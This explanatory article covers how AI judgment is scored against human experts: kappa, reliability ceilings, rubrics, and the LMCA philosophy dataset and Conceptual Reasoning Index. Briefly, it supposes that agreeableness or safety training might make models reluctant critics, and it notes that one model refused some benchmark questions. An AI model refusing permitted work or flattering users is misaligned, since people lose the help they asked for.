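# Checking the judgment of AI systems against human experts

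## Why the judgment of AI systems is checked against human experts

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People consult them about treatments, contracts, research plans and moral questions, and many of these questions have no list of correct answers. To assess the models' judgment, researchers therefore collect answers or ratings from experts in the field, give a model the same material, and measure how closely it agrees with the experts. They usually use an expert benchmark, a set of tasks that scores a model against experts' answers, ratings or criteria.

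A score that compares an AI system with human experts can be no more reliable than the experts' own judgment, and experts in some professions judge far better than those in others. The score's meaning also depends on what the experts did for the benchmark and how often they would have agreed with each other.

### Questions with and without an answer key

Judgment here means weighing considerations to reach an assessment when no fixed procedure settles the answer. Anyone who carefully reads a used car's mileage and adds up its repair bills will get the same figures, but deciding whether the car is worth the asking price takes judgment. The buyer has to weigh the low mileage against the rust and the seller's vagueness about an old accident, and two sensible buyers may disagree.

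Testing a model is fairly routine when there is an answer key, because the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a model that writes a small program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the program does not return 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. Many professions have no comparable test. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, ask what outcome could possibly reflect the quality of a film review, an instructor's grade or a magistrate's sentence.

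Many questions lie in between, because they have an answer but it comes late. For example, it takes time to learn whether a patient recovers or a forecast event happens. These outcomes are external consequences, meaning what happens in the world after someone makes a judgment, observed independently of anyone's opinion of the reasoning. Such an outcome can serve as a reference standard, which is whatever one compares a judgment with to decide whether it is right. A mathematical proof or a panel of experts can also serve as a reference standard.

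The questions at the far end are what Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call conceptual questions in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. These have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is an example. The Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. Many practical subjects involve both kinds of question. For example, mathematics can settle whether a given list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, but which requirements a voting system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

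### The case for experts

Experts see errors that other people miss. Huyen observes that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's sums, but very few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. Fluent writing makes errors even harder to spot. Readers can easily tell that a garbled summary of a book is bad, but they may have to read the book to check a coherent one.

Expert knowledge can also contradict what an informed outsider would expect. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain at first how they did it. By questioning them about particular incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of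 which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A grader who knew only the adult signs would have marked some of the nurses' correct judgments as mistakes.

Another reason to use experts is speed. It may take years to learn whether a treatment plan was wise, and a conceptual question has no outcome to wait for, but an expert can give a verdict the same day. The raters who worked with Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to read a short argument and a critique of it and to rate the critique. Experts' verdicts can also be reused. For example, fraud analysts can label a batch of transactions once, and developers can then use those labels to compare successive models.

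Medicine and science already rely on expert judgment, despite its faults. Hospitals bring difficult cases to boards of specialists, and journals send manuscripts to referees without waiting to see whether the findings hold up. Researchers who grade an AI model by expert opinion are extending this practice.

There is some direct evidence that agreement among competent people carries information about the truth. Weiss and colleagues chose two tasks with indisputably right answers and then scored people as if the answers were unknown. Twenty college students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted from nine locations. The researchers ranked the participants by accuracy, then ranked them again by how close each came to the group's average response. The two rankings correlated highly in both experiments. They also tried an index that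 uses no outside standard at all: how differently a person responds to different cases, divided by how much the same person wavers when the same case returns. That ranking correlated with accuracy at 0.46 for the arithmetic and 0.68 for the golf. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

This supports using consensus as what Weiss and colleagues call a "silver standard", a substitute for a gold standard, but only when the group is competent. Students who all round their numbers before multiplying will agree with one another and still be wrong. Someone also has to decide who belongs in the group, which is difficult.

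### Where expertise is real

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgment, while Klein studied skilled decision makers such as the commanders of firefighting companies. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they concluded that intuitive skill develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning that what a person can observe has a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

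A fire commander meets both conditions. Buildings about to collapse very probably give early signs, and a commander who misreads them finds out within minutes. A stock trader does not, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters don't either, judging by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters. People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

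An expert's confidence does not help tell these cases apart. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from learned cues or from a rough shortcut, and weak but consistent evidence produces strong conviction. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew each of them, but statistics from the training school showed that the validity of his assessments was near zero.

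Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Researchers who thought experts were poor judges had mostly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had studied static fields such as physics. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of his account, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants gain real skill from experience. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts gain much less. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm, so knowing that physicians rated the answers is of little use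 without knowing what they were rating.

Experts in irregular fields are also inconsistent. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. Others had diagnosed the patients independently. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's decisions, then compared the two on new cases. The formula almost always did better than the clinician, although it used only the clinician's own weights, applied the same way every time. A later review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons, most in clinical psychology and medicine, found that statistical rules did better than human judges in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

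Benchmark builders seldom test for any of this when they recruit. They rely on degrees, job titles and years of practice, much as researchers on expertise often rely on the opinion of peers. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn against defining expertise by reputation or style of reasoning instead of superior, reproducible performance.

This result is awkward for expert benchmarks because researchers rely most on experts in fields that have no other check, and experts in those fields rarely learn that they were wrong. Philosophers, for example, can't check their views on free will against a known correct answer.

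### Grading an argument without knowing the answer

One reply to the objection is that an expert can see that an argument for an answer is bad without knowing the answer. Cooper and colleagues base their method on this claim. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the theory breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody can certify whether utilitarianism is true. But if Alice said from the start that she was concerned only with finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and both utilitarians and their opponents can see that. Few of the large debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

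Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to intuitive judgments, which come to mind without conscious reasoning, whereas a rater who works through an argument with written criteria reasons more slowly. Their examples suggest that recognising a good answer takes less skill than finding one. Bobby Fischer saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters could not find alone, but the weaker players could appreciate his move once someone led them through it. In a word puzzle that asks what "dive", "light" and "rocket" have in common, few people quickly find "sky", but everyone accepts it as the answer.

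Cooper and colleagues tested the claim. Four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored part of the set, all without seeing one another's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change their scores merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but three remained large. In one case, as the claim predicts, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

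Still, this evidence is modest. There were few raters, several of them had built the dataset together, and people who talk for hours tend to converge whatever their instructions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. They also found that some arguments appeal to intuition, and that raters then relied on their own intuitions. Raters usually had reasons for scores near the top and bottom of the scale, but between about 0.2 and 0.8 they sometimes differed and could find no concrete cause.

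So the reply seems strongest where a critic can point to a specific flaw, such as a missing premise or an objection that misses its target. It is weaker where the rater must decide how much weight to give a sound but inconclusive point. Even when an argument is sound, there may be a better argument against its conclusion that nobody has thought of, and careful grading won't reveal it.

### What experts do in a benchmark

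A score of 80% on a test "evaluated by experts" means different things depending on what the experts did. They may have written the tasks, the answers or the grading criteria, graded the output, or taken the test themselves.

**Writing tasks.** Experts who write a benchmark's questions decide what it covers, so a model's score measures its performance on the questions they thought worth asking. The answers may come from elsewhere, as when an engineer sets a programming problem and a computer runs the solution, but often the same person supplies both questions and answers. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes a benchmark of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on the subject, wrote the great majority of them, and Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently validated them all. Her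 check guards against slips, but offers less protection against a view that both specialists share.

When experts supply the answer key for a judgment call, the score measures agreement with them. A fraud-detection model that scores 95% has matched the analysts' labels on 95% of transactions. If the analysts wrongly cleared a transaction and the model flags it, the flag is scored as an error. Such a test can therefore show that a model matches the experts, but not that its judgment is better than theirs.

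Open questions have too many good answers for an answer key, so experts often write a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric's criteria as explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the grading. A holistic judgment gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric breaks everything into yes-or-no items. Chen and colleagues classify HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, as atomic.

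In an invented example, a physician attaches three criteria to a question about chest pain: 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about breathlessness and 2 for mentioning current medication. An answer that meets the first two earns 8 of 10 points, or 80%, which measures how much of the physician's list it covered. A dangerous suggestion that the physician had not foreseen would not lower the score, and a long answer that mentions everything has an advantage over a short one that picks out what matters.

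With a rubric, an autograder, which is a language model that grades answers, can also do the marking in place of a human expert. This saves a great deal of money, but the autograder can make errors of its own. Huyen reviews experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 and an early Claude model, acting as judges, favoured their own answers and preferred longer answers with factual errors to shorter correct ones. Those models are long out of date and newer ones may do better, but the risk is a reason to compare an autograder with human graders before trusting it.

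In grading, experts read what the model produced and rate how good it is. Unlike an answer key, grading can credit a model for doing better than the experts would have done, since a rater can recognise a good answer that he or she would not have found. But the score depends on how strict the raters are and whether they can guess which answers came from a machine, so an average of 7 out of 10 from one panel is not comparable with a 7 from another. Cooper and colleagues use expert grades indirectly. Experts and a model grade the same critiques, and the model's score reflects how closely its grades follow the experts' grades.

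An expert baseline is the score that human experts get when they do the tasks themselves. Without one, a model's score of 62% is hard to interpret, because experts might have scored 55% or 90%. The baseline depends on who took the test and how hard they tried. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues object that much earlier research on the persuasiveness of language models compared them with weak human opponents. They set a model, Llama 3.1 405B, against 20 experienced debaters, who served as the baseline, in 100 debates of six turns each. Five independent raters scored every debate without knowing which side was the model. Weaker debaters would have made the model look better, and careless raters would have made the difference between the two sides harder to detect.

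### Agreement, reliability and ceilings

The experts' disagreements affect all of these scores. Inter-rater agreement is how closely experts agree when they rate the same item independently. Its simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. That percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented for illustration, except where a source is named.

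Suppose that two physicians sort patients into "urgent" and "not urgent", that each calls half of them urgent, and that they agree on 80%. Had each tossed a coin, they would have agreed on 50%: on "urgent" a quarter of the time and on "not urgent" another quarter. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

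kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If urgent cases are rare and each physician calls only 10% of patients urgent, chance agreement rises to 82%, because both usually say "not urgent". Kappa then falls to about −0.11, even with the same 80% raw agreement. The two physicians never agree on which patient is urgent, but readers couldn't tell that from the 80% alone.

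For ratings on a scale, researchers more often use correlations, and interpreting these requires the concept of reliability. Each rating can be treated as the sum of a signal, which is the quality all the raters are trying to measure, and noise, which is whatever is peculiar to this rater on this day. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the signal. If it is 0.72, then 72% of the variation comes from the signal and 28% from noise. The ratings of two raters with this reliability and independent noise will correlate at 0.72.

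A perfect judge would report the signal with no noise, but its scores still would not correlate perfectly with the rater's, because the rater's scores contain noise. The correlation would be the square root of the reliability, and the square root of 0.72 is about 0.85. This is the ceiling, the highest score expected even of a perfect judge, given the noise in the experts' ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an estimated ceiling of about the same figure for the philosophy benchmark.

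Readers often confuse two scores in the example. A model that scores 0.72 agrees with the expert as well as a second expert would, while 0.85 is the highest score the test can measure. A model that scores 0.80 therefore agrees with the expert more than a second expert would and is close to the test's limit, although a casual reader may think it falls a fifth short of perfect. A consistent judge can agree with noisy raters more often than they agree with one another. Huyen reports a real case of this, in raw percentages. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

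Benchmark builders can raise the ceiling by averaging the ratings of several experts. Averaging two raters leaves the signal variance at 0.72 but halves the variance from independent noise, from 0.28 to 0.14. Reliability rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.14), or about 0.84, and the ceiling to about 0.91. Four raters raise the ceiling to about 0.95, so each additional expert adds less for the same cost.

Correlations between experts vary widely by field, which makes it risky to compare a model's raw scores across fields. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, but 0.60 among judges who estimated a publication's yearly advertising pages. Under the simple model above, these would put the ceiling against a single expert at roughly 0.87 to 0.89 for the medical tasks and 0.77 for the advertising task. A model that scored 0.75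 on both would still have considerable room to improve in medicine but almost no measurable room on the advertising task.

The arithmetic assumes that experts err independently, but people who trained at the same schools and read the same journals probably do not. If the 0.72 that two experts have in common consists of 0.52 truth and 0.20 shared mistake, they still correlate at 0.72, and a researcher cannot detect the mistake from their ratings. A model that has learned the profession's view, including its error, can reach a correlation of 0.85 with an expert, while a model that judges every case correctly reaches only 0.72, the square root of 0.52. Adding raters from the same profession would not change which model scores higher. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) makes the general point that ratings may fail to measure what researchers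 want even after they account for disagreement among raters. To find out which model is correct, a researcher would need a reference standard from outside the profession, such as a proof or an outcome, although outcomes are also noisy.

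## Philosophical argument, where expert ratings are the only check

Philosophy has no proofs or outcomes to check answers to its main questions against, so researchers can test how well a language model reasons about them only by comparing it with people who have thought about them for a long time.

In one detailed attempt, Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of rated arguments, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Most of the team now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They want models to help with questions about the risks of AI that nobody can settle by experiment, so they needed a way to measure whether models are good at this.

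The September 2025 paper on the LMCA dataset covers 951 rated critiques. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts, with 2,140 ratings in all (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The detailed checks on the raters come from the 2025 version, and the latest scores come from the 2026 version.

### Grading one objection at a time

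Each item in LMCA pairs a position text, which can be a one-line claim or a whole essay, with a critique meant to refute it. Raters judge only how much one objection weakens one argument for a position, so they don't have to decide whether, say, approval voting is a good way to run elections.

This design depends on the claim that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially in context and one aspect at a time. It also depends on the assumption that grading arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues give little support for that assumption, beyond observing that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments. A high LMCA score is therefore evidence that a model can tell good objections from bad ones, but much weaker evidence that the model's own views on ethics or free will deserve trust.

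The positions come mostly from books, magazines, blogs, online forums and students' coursework. They cover decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many critiques, had their best automated judges rate them all, and picked from those on which the judges disagreed. They also included some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the judges were right. This selection probably makes LMCA harder for models than a random sample of critiques, so a model's errors on it may overstate how often the model misjudges ordinary arguments.

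### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
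| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

A critique can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, which casual graders might miss. A critique that makes only true but trivial remarks gets full marks for correctness but doesn't weaken the position. If a critique has one decisive argument among nine bad ones, it loses marks for correctness but not for strength, because the decisive argument still works. An appeal to authority has a strength of 0. For example, "most philosophers think dualism is false" does not count against a position that defends dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. A complaint that the position "does not justify its claims" also has a strength of 0 if it doesn't say which claims or why.

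A centrality of 0.5 means that someone who fully believed the position should become half as confident in it if the claims under attack turned out to be false. A strength of 0.5 means that the critique should halve that person's confidence in those claims. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, so the critique refutes a quarter of the position.

The researchers score a model only on the product of centrality and strength, because raters often cannot say which of the two numbers should be low. For example, one position in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees voters from thinking strategically. A critique replies that a voter who likes A and B but hates C still has to guess whether C could win before deciding whether to vote for B as well. Two raters, Emery Cooper and Lukas Finnveden, both rated this critique 0.35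 overall. Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94, so their products are close, at about 0.34 and 0.32. Finnveden took the critique to target a less important claim than Cooper did, and rated it more successful against that claim.

To set the overall rating, the rater starts with the product and adjusts for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation buried in muddled and mistaken text may get only 0.5.

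### A mistake by Claude Opus 4

One item concerns the is/ought gap, the view associated with David Hume that purely factual statements never entail what anyone ought to do. The position text gives a short argument that is supposed to bridge the gap. Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, which is a moral conclusion from two premises that look factual.

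Three experts gave overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the critique that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks morality is an illusion can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The same experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, that the "ought" is in the second premise, which says that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Since some of those beliefs are about duty, anyone who asserts this premise has already taken a moral position.

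Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9. Its written reasoning included the fact that defeats the critique, which is that the first premise merely describes a belief, but still ended with the conclusion that the premise covertly adds moral content. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors on the dataset, but they consider it fairly typical in kind, since the model reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning. When they put rated examples into the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

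The example is useful because readers can check the experts' reason for themselves. The difference between 0.05 and 0.9 is also too large to be a matter of taste. Many other items, including the approval voting critique, are less clear.

### Turning ratings into a score

The researchers had to choose carefully how to compare a model's ratings with the experts'. A common method is to square the difference between the two ratings of each critique and average the results. On LMCA, this method favors models whose ratings stay close to the average. The average overall rating is a little above 0.3, and a program that gave every critique that rating without reading it would do better than all but a few of the leading models of 2025.

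They therefore also checked whether a model ranks critiques in the right order. Their main measure in 2025 was the weighted pairwise ranking error. For every pair of critiques of the same position, it adds a penalty if the model prefers the one experts rated lower. The penalty is the difference between the experts' two ratings, so ranking a terrible critique above a superb one adds a much larger penalty than misordering two mediocre ones.

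Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts rate three critiques of one position 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and that a model rates them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. There are three pairs:

- First and second: the experts prefer the first by 0.5, but the model prefers the second. The penalty is 0.5.
- First and third: the model agrees that the first is better. The penalty is 0.
- Second and third: the model agrees that the second is better. The penalty is 0.

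The error is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. If the model had rated the first two critiques equally, the penalty would have been half as large, for an error of about 0.08. The final score averages these errors over all the positions.

The error of 0.17 can be compared with that of random guessing, which gets half the pairs wrong on average. On these three critiques, the expected error from guessing is half of 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3, divided by three, or about 0.27. On the real dataset, guessing had a lower error, 0.173, because experts often gave similar ratings to critiques of the same position. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, less than half that of guessing. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.099 and the older GPT-4o 0.146, while a few of the smallest models did no better than chance. The margins of error were around 0.02, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little.

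Newer and larger models generally did better, though Cooper and colleagues had not assumed they would. Companies train models partly to please users, and a model that has learned to be agreeable might be a poor critic. Safety training might also make a model reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. If these effects exist, they were too small to reverse the trend.

The ranking error ignores a good deal of information, including six of the seven ratings and every position that has only one critique. For a fuller comparison the researchers used a second measure, which averages the gaps between a model's ratings and an expert's:

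loss = 0.5 × gap in overall rating + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

If the expert rated a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss counts only the gaps in clarity and overall rating, each with a weight of one half, because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't say much about its strength. A loss of 0 means the ratings are identical. These losses can't be compared with ranking errors, which are on a different scale.

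### How closely the experts agreed

By this second measure, human experts in 2025 were closer to one another than GPT-5 was to them. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5's loss on the same critiques was 0.208, about 50% higher. Two other raters, Alexander Kastner and Chi Nguyen, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with Cooper, where GPT-5's losses were 0.204 and 0.211 respectively. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance but had not reached it.

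The test in which four to six raters discussed the same 52 critiques supports the same conclusion. Each rater's average loss, measured against the group's final average, was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 after it. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the final average included their own scores but not GPT-5's.

Much of the initial difference came from oversights. Before Cooper saw anyone else's ratings, she went back over most of her own, and her loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the verdicts of the best automated judges, but felt that these helped much less than looking again. Elsewhere in the dataset, she also checked her largest disagreements with the strongest models. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also risks shifting the reference standard towards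 the models it is supposed to test.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. Another concerned a critique of the claim that only other people's actions can make someone unfree, and that poverty therefore does not reduce freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth, and suggests it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Raters differed on how compelling the comparison was, and their overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

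The last case was a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. One rater gave this critique 0.13 and another gave it 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy must already have considered this right and decided to override it. The researchers call such a point "priced in", and it gets little credit because the proposer has already considered it.

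More often, lasting disagreements were about what a text meant. Critiques by language models were especially difficult because some seemed to make a correct point by accident, then continued in a way that suggested the model had not understood it. Raters had to decide how much credit to give for a good objection that they might have read into the text themselves.

### One rater and one circle

The most serious objection to LMCA is that, for most items, a model's score measures how well it predicts one person's judgment. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the 2026 version.

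The cross-checks answer much of this objection. If Cooper's ratings were idiosyncratic, those of Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen would not have been closer to hers than GPT-5's were. Her individual ratings are noisy, but averaging over hundreds of critiques reduces the noise's effect on a comparison between two models.

The cross-checks do not help if the raters share a bias. By 2026 the four main raters belonged to the same team and had spent hours discussing how to rate, so they may miss the same things. One position in the dataset is that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, roughly the idea that an act can't be wrong unless it is worse for some particular person. On such a view, nobody is worse off, because the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find this persuasive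 at first, but there are well-known arguments against it. A rater who knows and accepts those arguments might give the critique a lower rating, while a rater from another tradition might think it decisive. The LMCA raters tried to strike a balance, but they did not always agree on what it should be.

Cooper and colleagues reply that rating arguments instead of conclusions reduces the influence of such views. They report that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences of opinion about the underlying question did. Raters also tried to consider what other people would find intuitive. But the team accepts that some subjectivity remains, because a critique sometimes denies a contentious premise, for instance that God exists, and the rater then has to take a side.

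This account seems fair, but all the evidence comes from inside the group. A better test would be to give the same 52 critiques and the rubric to philosophers who had no part in the project. If their ratings came as close to Cooper's as Oesterheld's did, the worry about a shared milieu would be much weaker.

Experts' standards may also shift as they get used to AI. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised philosophical responses and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but narrowed what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study is small, and the scholars may have been right to refine their standards. Still, it suggests that a philosopher's rating in one year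 may not be comparable with a rating two years later.

LMCA's written rubric gives some protection against this, because it defines each score without regard to whether the text is "real" philosophy. The interface also hid who had written each critique, but this was of limited help because raters could often tell when a language model had written it.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team combined LMCA with two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means the highest possible score. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each.

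The LMCA part no longer uses the ranking error. According to Epoch AI, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation does not penalise a model for being generally strict or lenient, and it can use positions that have only one critique. Because the metric changed, comparing the 2025 errors directly with the 2026 scores does not show how much models have improved.

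ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. For example, a model might say there is a 30% chance that fish are conscious, while a fresh copy says there is a 40% chance that fish are conscious and feel pain. At least one answer must be wrong, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. A person can see this without knowing anything about fish. Models generated close to 14,000 such tests of 18 types, and the index counts only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

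ACCoRD therefore needs no expert opinion about the philosophical question itself, but it can detect only inconsistency. An inconsistent model has certainly made a mistake somewhere, but a model could still score 100 with consistent beliefs that are all badly mistaken.

Oesterheld's DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which someone can accurately predict what the model will do, or in which the model interacts with near copies of itself. The best-known such puzzle is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both, but a question about what a particular theory recommends can still have a definite answer.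 Another 130 questions ask about models' attitudes to decision theory, and the team leaves these out of the index.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest realistic score on the whole index is about 91. Noise in the human ratings limits even an excellent judge to about 85 on LMCA, while 100 is possible on the other two tests:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of 10 August 2026, the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Most of its shortfall must come from LMCA and ACCoRD, because the best models have almost exhausted DTBench. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Fable 5 was also the company's strongest model on many other benchmarks but scored lower than Opus 5 on the index, so general ability and conceptual reasoning do not line up perfectly. (Fable 5 refused some questions, and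 the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.)

Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. They did not give an expert baseline for the index, but reported that on LMCA the human raters' scores still agreed with each other more than with the models' scores. Anthropic collaborated on the project and two of the six authors work there, which is another reason to want ratings from outside the group. However, an OpenAI model came first in the 2025 ranking.

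The LMCA part of the index measures only how well models judge arguments that others have written, but researchers can also use the dataset to test how well models write their own. They ask one model to write a new critique of a position that already has several rated critiques. They then give a second model the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings, and ask it to rate the new one. Cooper and colleagues say this produces fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add such a measure to the index later.

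### Whether more reasoning helps

Many recent models can "think" before they answer, producing a long stretch of reasoning that they have been trained to make useful. Thinking has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. One would expect it to help at least as much in philosophy, where careful reasoning is almost the whole task.

In 2025, thinking barely helped. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, where each pair was either the same model with and without thinking or two closely related versions. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were small compared with the margins of error. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly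 on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over well to conceptual questions.

A small test from 2026 seems at first to contradict this. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate critiques either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning first reduced its ranking error by almost a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. An open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, improved less, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

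The two experiments made different comparisons. In 2025 even the models without thinking were told to reason step by step before giving a rating, so the experiment measured what specially trained reasoning adds to ordinary written reasoning. The 2026 test compared written reasoning with none. Both results can be true if a model benefits from working through an argument but gains little from doing so in the style it learned for mathematics. Models also changed between the two tests, and Opus 4.8 may use its reasoning better than its predecessors. The 2026 test was too limited to separate these explanations.

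### Training a model on the experts' ratings

The same researchers then tried to teach Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques as the experts do. Expert ratings are scarce and slow to produce, and records of the experts' full reasoning are even scarcer, so the researchers trained the model on the ratings alone.

The model reads a position and a critique and immediately gives a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or digit, so the researchers averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 50% probability to 6 and 50% to 8, its rating is 7. This method takes little compute and gives the same rating every time, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning may give a different rating on each attempt.

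A model trained only to get the right average could give a critique a middling score by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits. The researchers instead trained the model to spread its probabilities in a bell shape around the expert's rating. This penalizes large misses much more than small ones, and it also allows for the experts' own uncertainty. They adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged.

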